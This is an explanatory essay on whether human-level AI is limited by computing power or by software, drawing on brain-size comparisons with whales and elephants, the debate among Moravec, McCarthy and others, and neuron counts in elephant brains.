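# Does human-level machine intelligence need more processing power than we have? The evidence from animal brains and computers

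## The argument from large brains, and what it would have to show

A machine would have human-level intelligence if it could do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as people do them. Its two main parts would be a computer, which carries out some number of elementary operations each second, and a program, which determines what those operations are. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about which of the two limits progress. Faster hardware, or more of it, would solve the problem if the limit is the computer, but if the limit is the program, existing hardware might already be enough and nobody yet knows what to run on it.

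One argument that machine intelligence needs the right program rather than more processing power comes from zoology. Whales and elephants have much larger brains than people but show no sign of understanding more, so, the argument goes, processing power alone cannot be what matters. *Brains of White Matter*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, gives a full version. It raises the worry that ever bigger computers will turn out to be "just" whale brains, and describes a scenario in which two school students in 2075 build an artificial intelligence from about 100 Pentium chips dug out of a landfill. The students' hardware is no better than what people had in 2005, but they know how to organise it.

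Here, "understanding" means only what tests can show, which is that an animal or machine solves new problems by grasping causes, rules or other minds, and not by habit alone.

### The argument in steps

1. Whales and elephants have larger brains than people.
2. A larger brain has more processing power, that is, it carries out more elementary operations per second.
3. Whales and elephants do not understand more than people do.
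4. So processing power is not what produces understanding.
5. So processing power is not what machines lack.

The brain sizes in step 1 are well established. An adult elephant's brain weighs 4,700 grams on average, against 1,400 for a person and 350 for a chimpanzee, according to *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants*, a review of research on elephant memory. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* puts the sperm whale's brain at up to 8 kilograms, between five and six times the weight of a human brain. *Methodology and Neuromarkers for Cetaceans' Brains* lists maximum weights of 9,200 grams for a sperm whale and 9,300 for a killer whale.

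A cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The usual explanation is that a bigger animal has more skin, larger retinas and more muscle fibres, and needs more brain tissue to handle them. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat with 16 times the body mass of a mouse has about 8 times the brain mass (16^¾ = 8). Biologists divide a species' actual brain mass by the mass expected from this rule and call the result the encephalization quotient, or EQ. The EQ is 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen.

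EQ makes the human brain look exceptional again, but it does not refute the argument. Even if a sperm whale used five of its brain's eight kilograms to run its body, the remaining three would be about twice the mass of an entire human brain.

### From brain mass to processing power

Step 2 is much less certain than step 1. A brain computes with signalling cells called neurons. Each neuron sends its output along a fibre called the axon, whose branches end in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Two brain regions come up constantly in comparisons between species. The cerebral cortex, which Fields calls the "rind" in *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?*, is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain and is central to perception, planning and flexible behaviour. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating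 movement.

A brain's weight tells us little about any of this. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so the neurons are less densely packed and signals have further to travel. Axons also take up a larger share of the volume. The rate of operations may also grow more slowly than the number of neurons, because neurons in larger brains probably don't need to fire as often, according to Scientific American.

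A review by the neurobiologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), found that the best predictor of intelligence among mammals combined the number of neurons in the cortex, their packing density, the distance between them, and the speed of signals along their axons. Dicke and Roth treat this combination as a measure of information-processing capacity. Humans rank highest on it, followed by apes and monkeys, with elephants and whales well below. If they are right, step 2 fails for the animals the argument relies on, because a whale is no longer an example of great processing power with modest results.

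Counting neurons instead of weighing brains does not easily fix this step in the argument. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found three times as many neurons in an elephant's brain as in a person's, but nearly all of the elephant's were in the cerebellum. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports that a 2.7-kilogram whale brain had fewer neurons than a human brain half its size.

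### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

Suppose whales and elephants have more processing power than people but understand less. Step 4 is still ambiguous. "Processing power is not what produces understanding" can mean that power alone does not produce it, or that power has little to do with it. This comparison would support only the first, weaker reading, but step 5 relies on the second.

If an animal has a larger brain than ours but is less intelligent, that is evidence that a lot of processing power is not enough for human-level intelligence. It does not show that a machine could reach that level with little processing power. It also doesn't tell us whether more processing power would help researchers who are still looking for the right algorithms. They might find them sooner if they could run many experiments at once.

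People who argue about computers and intelligence make three corresponding claims, often without separating them:

- Sufficiency: with enough processing power, understanding will follow.
- Necessity: below some amount of processing power, no program can produce understanding.
- Discovery: more processing power lets researchers find the right programs sooner.

A whale might be a counterexample to sufficiency, because it may have the processing power without the understanding. It can't be a counterexample to necessity, which would have to be something that understands a great deal with very little power. Crows and honeybees are candidates for that. Discovery concerns what researchers do with their computers, so no animal is an instance of it. Whales are at most indirect evidence against necessity. If organisation makes so much difference between brains, a better organised system might need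 less power than our brains do, but whales can't show how much less.

In practice, too, a person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers were a million times too slow. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, sent him a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy doubts that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the power, so he rejects the claim that more power is sufficient. He also thinks the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, so he rejects the claim that more power is necessary. Both views are consistent with his concession that the shortest path may include Moravec's million-fold increase.

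Hardly anyone claims that processing power alone is enough for human-level intelligence. The closest view is a plan criticized in the essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which is to estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms available. Even this plan relies on more than power, because the algorithms specify how to get from inputs to results.

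The AI researcher Samuel Albanie defended a more careful version in a December 2025 essay, excerpted in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026). Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing computer-vision systems by hand, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with vastly more computation beat them. His experience suggests that, given a workable learning algorithm, performance depends mostly on processing power. The New Savanna blogger replies that processing power is necessary but not sufficient, because today's language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text) have a limited design.

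Whales are weak evidence against Albanie's argument because whales and people differ in many ways besides brain size, including the layout of the cortex, the size of the neurons, the body and the way of life. A fairer test would compare brains of roughly the same design but different sizes. Comparisons among people come closer to that, and Slate Star Codex reports that people with larger brain volumes tend to be somewhat smarter, other things being equal. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asks what kinds of thought might become possible with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times the human number.

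### What machines have, and when

Step 5 also depends on an unstated premise, that machines already have enough processing power. Without that premise, the argument would apply equally well to a pocket calculator, because steps 1 to 4 include no claim about computers.

To supply the premise, we have to measure the processing power of computers, which people in the field call "compute". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal ("floating-point") numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Running compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the system by learning. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

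Training a system can take far more processing power than running it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) pictured factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power that would fit in a robot. They would work through large sets of training examples and condense the results into efficient programs, which the makers would copy into any number of robots with modest processors. Such a robot would have enough power to run its program but not to do the training that produced it.

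"Available" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the processing power of one chip, of a cluster (many chips connected to work on a single job), or of all the chips in the world, most of which are in use for other things and couldn't work as one machine anyway. The world's chips could together have enough processing power for human-level intelligence even if a single chip does not.

The argument also goes out of date as computers improve. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that a computer that did a million instructions per second cost about a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. He projected that $10,000 would buy 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, which was then his estimate for the whole brain. Others have put the brain's rate a thousand times higher. Whichever figure is right, the processing power of computers relative to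 brains has grown by many powers of ten since 1976.

### When power is the binding constraint

The discovery claim is that computing power is the binding constraint on progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little until computing power increases. In his 1998 chapter, Moravec wrote that the growth of computing power "paced" the arrival of intelligent machines. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged this by asking why, if it were so, we shouldn't fire nearly all the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

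Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and an ordinary computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer does 100 million instructions per second in year 1, full human performance takes a million times that, and the price of computing halves every year. A million is about twenty doublings, so 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers have adequate machines in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each have them in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. So past some point, the limit on progress is the number of researchers rather than their computers. Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how many successful trials a given mix of researchers and machines produces.

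Hanson raised a second difficulty, which is harder to answer. Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, where progress had followed hardware speed. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge. Progress in AI as a whole may not be limited by any single factor.

### Testing for understanding

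Step 3 is harder to establish than it sounds. Moravec rejected it in 1976. He thought modern humans were "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet" and credited our success to culture. McCarthy replied that we probably are, but neither offered a test that could settle the matter. Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, argue that the large brains of whales and dolphins evolved to support complex mental abilities. This is a weaker claim than Moravec's, because an animal can have complex abilities and still understand less than a person does.

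Experimenters usually test for understanding by giving an animal a new problem, then changing the details to see whether it has grasped the principle or merely learned a routine. Anecdotes rarely allow that second step. Moravec tells of elephants whose owners hung bells on them. The elephants stuffed the bells with mud before stealing bananas at night. They may have understood that mud would silence a bell, but the story also fits an elephant learning a habit after its bell once filled with mud by accident and it ate undisturbed.

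Controlled tests can also be biased towards creatures like us. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* ranks elephants below chimpanzees in tool use and in recognising themselves in a mirror. In the standard mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on the animal's body where it can see the mark only by reflection, then watches whether the animal touches that spot. This suits a species that has hands and relies on sight. An animal that attends more to smell may ignore the mark, and a whale could not touch it. Fields wonders how different life on earth would have been if humans had had the same brains but flippers instead of hands. Tests that rely on spoken instructions or pointing have the same bias.

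The Technium proposes hiding a parrot, a chimpanzee and a dolphin behind a screen, and predicts that nobody could tell from their answers which was which. But whoever designs the test has to choose whether the animals answer with a beak, a hand or a whistle.

With machines there is also the opposite risk of finding understanding where there is none. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that digit span, the ability to repeat back a long string of numbers, goes along with other intellectual abilities in children but is trivial for a computer. He adds that chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for a human player's understanding. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, can err in both directions. An intelligent machine could fail because it knew too little about people, and, in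 McCarthy's words, some people "are easily led into believing that a rather dumb program is intelligent". Testing modern language models is further complicated because they have learned from a large share of the written record, which may include the test questions.

Researchers can reduce these errors by testing each ability in several ways, with tests that suit the subject's senses and means of acting, and with problems it cannot have seen. This is laborious but feasible for chimpanzees and computer programs. Nobody can bring a sperm whale into a laboratory, so for the animal with the most striking brain in the argument, step 3 rests largely on an absence of evidence.

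## Moravec and McCarthy: were the computers too slow, or the programs not good enough?

Hans Moravec thought whales might be about as clever as their brain size suggests, so he did not see them as a difficulty. In the mid-1970s he was at Stanford's AI laboratory, writing programs that used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. A large program needed several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a revision of a 1976 essay, Moravec argued that the field's computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at what people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing.

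### Where Moravec put the whales

Moravec ranked nervous systems by number of neurons. A hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay fixed in one place, a thousand for a slug, and a million for a bee, whose behaviour is fast but stereotyped. Seeing images takes a billion, and near-human intelligence takes about a hundred billion. He also charted processing power, using a unit he had devised. The sperm whale ranks highest, with humans a little lower and chimpanzees lower still. The computer that most AI researchers were using has about a hundredth of a bee's processing power.

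Moravec supported his high ranking of whales and elephants by writing that dolphins are as good as people at many kinds of problem solving, "and perhaps at language", and that killer whales plan better than dolphins do. Working elephants in India usually learn 500 commands, and he thought this number was limited by the range of jobs their owners had for them. He described the evidence on dolphins as many anecdotes and a few controlled experiments. He also wrote that elephant brains are five times the size of human brains, but modern weights put the ratio at a little over three. This correction makes little difference on his chart, which spans eleven powers of ten.

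Chimpanzees, with brains a third the size of ours, and gorillas, with brains half the size, had learned some human sign language. Moravec therefore expected trainers could get similar results from animals with larger brains, even if they were less like us.

Even if he was wrong about whales, his complaint about computers would still hold, because it depends only on the claim that a machine with far less processing power than a brain can't do what the brain does.

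### The first derivation: seeing

The standard AI computer was the PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, which had cost about half a million dollars new. Moravec compared it with the human visual system in five steps:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so the eye in effect sends the brain a picture of a million points.
2. The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as picking out edges. So the brain performs about a thousand operations on each picture.
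3. The eye handles ten pictures a second, which makes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of these million-point operations per second.
4. A PDP-10 running a carefully written program needs at least 160 seconds for a single one.
5. The brain is therefore faster by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

A computer can skip the parts of a picture where an operation isn't needed, so Moravec reduced the result to 100,000 PDP-10s.

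Step 2 is the weakest. It assumes that the cortex processes a picture as the retina does, layer after layer, with about as much computation in each layer. If the true number of operations were a hundred instead of a thousand, the answer would fall tenfold.

How the computer does the work matters even more. Researchers who wrote in Lisp, a convenient language popular in AI, and ran it through an interpreter would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. Engineers who took PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for this one job would need far fewer, "perhaps only one!" So Moravec's figures range from one machine to ten million. But to rewire a computer for vision, engineers would first have to know exactly which operations vision consists of.

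### The second derivation: counting states

Moravec also wanted a measure of processing power that would apply to any system. He observed that things that compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock is highly predictable. Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and each move takes t seconds. Its processing power is then log₂(N)/t bits per second.

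A PDP-10 can execute any of 2⁵ instructions in one microsecond, using any of 2⁴ accumulators (fast internal stores) and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That gives 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. Different sequences of instructions can end in the same state, so Moravec lowered the figure to about 8.5 million bits per second.

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to switch once a millisecond. Together they can move to any of 2^(40 billion) states, so the formula gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second. Dividing by the PDP-10's figure gives 4.7 million, which he called "about a million".

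The number of neurons makes little difference. Elsewhere in the same essay Moravec put it at a hundred billion, which would multiply the result by only two and a half. It matters more that he counted a full bit per neuron each millisecond, which is right only if a neuron is as likely to fire as not. A neuron that fires ten times a second is active in one millisecond out of a hundred and contributes about 0.08 bits, which would cut the brain's total roughly twelvefold. Moravec mentioned that unequal probabilities give lower values, but he didn't reduce his figure for the brain. Unpredictability is also a doubtful measure of computing, since a device that produced random noise would score very high.

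Moravec's choice of what to count has the largest effect on his comparison. He counted individual components for the brain but instructions for the computer, and each instruction uses many components. He also did the calculation using the computer's components. A processor with 100,000 devices that can each switch in 100 nanoseconds has a potential of 10¹² bits per second, which puts the brain ahead by a factor of only 40.

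So most of the million-fold gap comes from running programs on a general-purpose machine. An engineer who knew what circuit to build could avoid much of that overhead, which means the gap is partly due to a lack of knowledge. The two derivations also support each other less than they seem to, because both compare a brain wired for its task with a general-purpose computer.

### Brute force, and a forecast for 1988

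Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics nearly perfect before they could leave the ground. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and the refinements can come later. He believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only faster machines. Meanwhile, researchers were spending years searching for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist.

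His own work on the vehicle was an example. It often took him hours to process the tens of pictures he needed to tell whether a change to the program had helped. Some promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

Moravec expected computers to have enough processing power within ten years. He estimated that at 1978 prices, $1,000 of parts bought in bulk would make a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so a million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such computers. If software kept pace, he thought, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear around then, and fifteen years later they would cost as little as a pocket calculator.

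Moravec's hardware forecast was wrong by a wide margin. According to his later figures, $1,000 in 1990 bought a low-end personal computer that did a million instructions per second, roughly the speed of one PDP-10. He had expected that much power to cost about a dollar, though part of the gap arises because his forecast was for bare components and the $1,000 was for a finished computer. Because the power he predicted didn't arrive, nobody found out in the 1980s whether it would have produced intelligence.

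### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, had replied to an early draft in May 1976 with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that more power was either sufficient or necessary, and he disputed several of Moravec's claims. He was unimpressed by the zoology, and called Moravec's speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out".

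His most important objection is to the claim about brute force, which he called "simply false". Speed is the obstacle only if someone already has a program that would work on a fast enough computer, because running a wrong program faster doesn't correct its answers.

McCarthy then argued from Moravec's own numbers that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture overnight. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. On the KL-10, the laboratory's newer model, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or under nine hours.

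This is a strong reply, because a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one and finish later. The million-fold gap explains why a robot couldn't see in time to steer, but not why no program could make sense of a still photograph. Moravec's best answer comes from his own experiments. If he needed twenty pictures to judge each change to a program, and each picture took 44 hours, testing each change would take more than five weeks. A researcher can run a finished program at that speed but can hardly develop one. In effect Moravec was defending the discovery claim, which McCarthy had already allowed for when he conceded that the shortest path might include the million-fold increase.

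They also disagreed about what to conclude from evolution. Moravec pointed out that complex behaviour had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, and inferred that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design. McCarthy objected to any argument that machines should use networks of neurons because animals do, since evolution can't reach every design that an engineer can. He added that he might have misread Moravec on this. The leading programs in vision and language are now artificial neural networks, so the animals' design was a better hint than McCarthy allowed, though this doesn't make the inference from animals valid.

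### "If only we knew how to program them"

McCarthy held the same view three decades later. In his 2007 introduction to the field, he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also proposed that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't yet understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently.

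It is hard to see how McCarthy's claim could be refuted. Someone could prove him right by writing an efficient enough program, as people have since tried to do for chess on old machines. But if a program succeeds by using enormous computing power, by his rule that is another sign of missing understanding. Failure to find the efficient program after many years would be only weak evidence against him, since it might still exist.

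He was more specific about the board game Go, which programs played very badly in 2007. McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness". He thought that human players divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, and that programs played badly because programmers had not worked out how to make a computer do this. He expected AI research to overcome the weakness eventually.

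In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. McCarthy was right that this would take new ideas, but DeepMind's researchers did not program in the mechanism he had described. They trained neural networks to judge whole positions, combined them with a search through possible moves, and ran both on a great deal of hardware. The result fits Moravec's view at least as well as McCarthy's.

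### The estimate of 1998

Moravec returned to the subject with a simpler calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS.

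That is about a hundred times his 1970s estimate of a million PDP-10s, which at just under 1 MIPS each come to roughly a million MIPS. In between, he used a figure of ten million MIPS. His estimate rose as computers improved, but more slowly than their speed did.

The last step of the new calculation, like the argument from whales, assumes that twice as much brain tissue does twice as much computing. The evidence on how neurons change in larger brains counts against this assumption. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper, preferred to count neurons. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make Moravec's estimate ten to a hundred times too high. (Sandberg wrote "too small", apparently a slip.) But when he counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more than Moravec. More recent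 estimates also differ widely.

Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because, if two small neurons take the same resources as one large one, evolution will favour whichever option computes more. He conceded that the retina might not be typical. It may do less computing per unit of volume than tissue elsewhere because it has to be thin and transparent, or more because vision is so important.

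Moravec found some support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

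Moravec also had to explain why AI had progressed so slowly while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. He argued that AI researchers hadn't shared in the improvement. Budgets shrank, the number of research groups grew, and people moved from large shared machines to cheap computers of their own, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to it doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read handwriting, recognise continuous speech and drive vehicles across the country.

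Other things changed in those years too, but Moravec described a way faster machines could have led to better programs. Around 1990, on 10 MIPS computers, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. A learning program has many more settings than a person could adjust, and adjusting them automatically takes computing power. On this account, some of the missing ideas were practical only on faster computers.

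Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030, and thought such machines would make economic sense at about $1,000. This time his hardware forecast was close. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at about $2,000. Nvidia rates it at roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, numerically equal to 100 million MIPS. The comparison is generous, because a graphics card does many simple operations side by side and can't apply all of that power to every program. Still, cheap hardware in Moravec's range now exists, and installing it doesn't give anyone a machine with human-level intelligence, though Moravec hadn't claimed that it would.

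### Speed or knowledge?

Hanson objected that many AI researchers were held back by a lack of knowledge rather than speed. Moravec replied that those researchers had misjudged what intelligence consists of. He wrote that McCarthy and others had tried to reach it by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", whereas most of our intuitive ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed that this conceded part of his point, and asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware.

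Moravec never quite answered the question. He agreed that if a few researchers suddenly received computers capable of 100 trillion operations per second, his estimate for a human brain, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He therefore accepted that brain-equivalent hardware would not be enough by itself. He maintained only that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998, and he expected larger systems to need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

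He also described a case in which extra processors had been nearly useless. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, twice the speed of his desktop computer. A machine's abilities are limited by both the number of processors and how they are connected, and the same is presumably true of brains.

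The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected more generally that machines need the right structure as well as speed. He cited the fifth-generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform and had achieved little. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than ours, he said, while computers had been short of power by a factor of a hundred million. The example makes it plausible that some minimum of power is necessary. But a mouse's brain is also organised differently from ours, so the example can't show how much of the mouse's shortfall in intelligence is due to size.

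### Deutsch and Goertzel in 2012

The disagreement came up again in October 2012, when the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, published an essay called "Creative blocks" in *Aeon Magazine*. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a program with all the cognitive abilities characteristic of people. In an abridged version on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

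Deutsch was sure that AGI is possible. The laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain, as precisely as we like. This result shows what computers can do in principle, but it doesn't establish how much time and memory would be enough, which was Moravec's subject.

Deutsch thinks the missing piece was philosophy. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In his view, most AI researchers wrongly assumed that a program could extract theories from repeated experience. He gave the example that he had seen years beginning with "19" for thousands of days, but was not surprised when they changed to "20", because he had an explanation of how dates work.

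Deutsch also argued that testing a program's output can't replace knowing how it should work. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by listing the right answers. Nobody can use this method to specify a program that explains dark matter, because whoever listed the acceptable explanations would already have done the creative work. Deutsch wrote that expecting an AGI without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough. Moravec, by contrast, had said that anything will fly with enough power.

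Readers on the forum LessWrong raised an objection in a thread titled *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. They argued that a program could find new explanations, though hopelessly slowly, by generating hypotheses at random, working out their consequences and discarding those that conflict with the data. Others answered that a method which would never finish is no solution, and that the unsolved problem is how to find good hypotheses quickly. This disagreement is again about how far processing power can make up for a poor search method. Another reader thought the calendar example unfair, because a person who predicts the year 2000 has learned from an enormous range of language, images and other experience, while a program restricted to a list of dates has not.

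Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, replied to Deutsch the same month in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He mainly blamed weak hardware, but also scarce funding and the difficulty of combining many complicated components into a system whose behaviour depends on every one of them. Goertzel thought researchers already had workable ideas and needed the means to try them, so his position is close to Moravec's.

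Hardware and funding have grown enormously since then, and the most capable AI systems have come from training neural networks to predict text. Deutsch doesn't regard these systems as a step towards AGI. If they are one, he was wrong about what had to come first, because their developers did not begin with Popper's philosophy. In a later exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he argued that human thinking consists mainly of choosing one's own motivations, whereas a program turns prompts into output. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

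## An elephant's brain: three times our neurons, a third of them where it may count

Moravec ranked elephants close to people based on little more than the weight of their brains. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published a count of the elephant's neurons, which gave people who think processing power matters a good reply to the argument from large brains. They can argue that understanding depends on the neurons of the cerebral cortex, and elephants have fewer of those than we do.

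### How to count the neurons in a brain

The older way to count neurons is to slice the brain thinly, count the cells in some of the slices and scale up. Researchers usually count nuclei, the compartments that hold each cell's DNA, and may count a nucleus twice if it lies partly in one slice and partly in the next. This error grows with the size of the nuclei relative to the thickness of the slices, according to *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis*. Modern slice-counting methods, known as stereology, avoid the double counting. But they work best on small, uniform regions with clear boundaries, according to *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue*, and an elephant's brain is large and varied.

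The elephant team used a method called the isotropic fractionator, which turns the tissue into a liquid that is the same throughout ("isotropic"):

1. Cut the brain into its parts and weigh each piece. The team cut half of the elephant's brain into 381 pieces.
2. Grind each piece in a detergent solution. The detergent breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact.
3. Add a dye that sticks to DNA and glows under a fluorescence microscope. Record the volume of the liquid and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
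4. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume.
5. Add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. The share of nuclei it marks gives the share of cells that are neurons.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes a protocol in which researchers count four samples of each liquid, with 60 to 300 nuclei per sample. Suppose a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei. That makes a million nuclei per millilitre, so 50 millilitres would contain 50 million. If a fifth of them carry NeuN, the piece of brain had 10 million neurons.

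The method has several sources of error. The nuclei may not be perfectly mixed, though *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, reports that the standard deviation between samples is usually no more than 10% of the average and never above 15%. Researchers also have to assume that every cell has exactly one nucleus. The antibody misses some neurons that don't produce NeuN, such as the mitral cells in the part of the brain that handles smell. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these cells as too few to matter when comparing species.

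*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that the isotropic fractionator, a machine-counted version of it and stereology gave similar results for one chimpanzee's visual cortex. None of the known errors is nearly as large as the threefold differences between elephants and people. A more serious limitation is that the isotropic fractionator grinds up the tissue, which destroys the neurons' shapes and connections, so it can't be used to count their synapses.

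### One elephant's brain

The brain came from an adult male African elephant killed in an authorised cull in Zimbabwe. The team counted the neurons in the right half and doubled the results. The human figures are averages from earlier work, and the one for the cerebellum is the total minus the other parts.

| Part of the brain | Elephant, weight | Elephant, neurons | Human, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
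| Cerebral cortex | 2,848 g | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Cerebellum | 1,172 g | 250.7 billion | about 69 billion |
| Everything else | 565 g | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 86 billion |

(The published total is 34 grams more than the sum of the parts, apparently because the weights of two small structures went into it twice.)

The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex but has about a third as many neurons. Only about 2% of the elephant's neurons are in its cortex, and 97.5% are in the cerebellum, which makes up a quarter of the brain's weight.

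Neurons are sparse in the elephant's cortex, as they tend to be in larger brains. A milligram of its grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies, has 3,661 neurons, compared with 21,450 in a person's. The elephant therefore has about six times as much grey matter per neuron.

The elephant has more neurons than we do only because its cerebellum has unusually many. Its cortex has a normal number for a cortex of that weight in the elephant's branch of the mammals. The mammals counted earlier had on average 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but this elephant had 44.8. At the usual ratio, its cerebellum would have about 24 billion neurons and its whole brain about 30 billion, roughly a third of the human total.

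The team studied only one elephant, and without more counts nobody knows how much elephants vary. But an earlier researcher multiplied the density of neurons in another elephant's cortex by its volume and got 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons, still only half the human figure.

The brain was also fairly ordinary for its species. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (Shah, Heise and colleagues, 2025) compiles brain weights from the researchers' own specimens and the literature. Adult male African elephants averaged 5,603 grams. The brain whose neurons were counted is listed at 5,250 grams, including the surrounding membranes and fluid, and its cerebellum takes up a typical share of the volume. This elephant would have needed nearly three times as many cortical neurons to match the average person. Another elephant seems unlikely to differ from it by that much.

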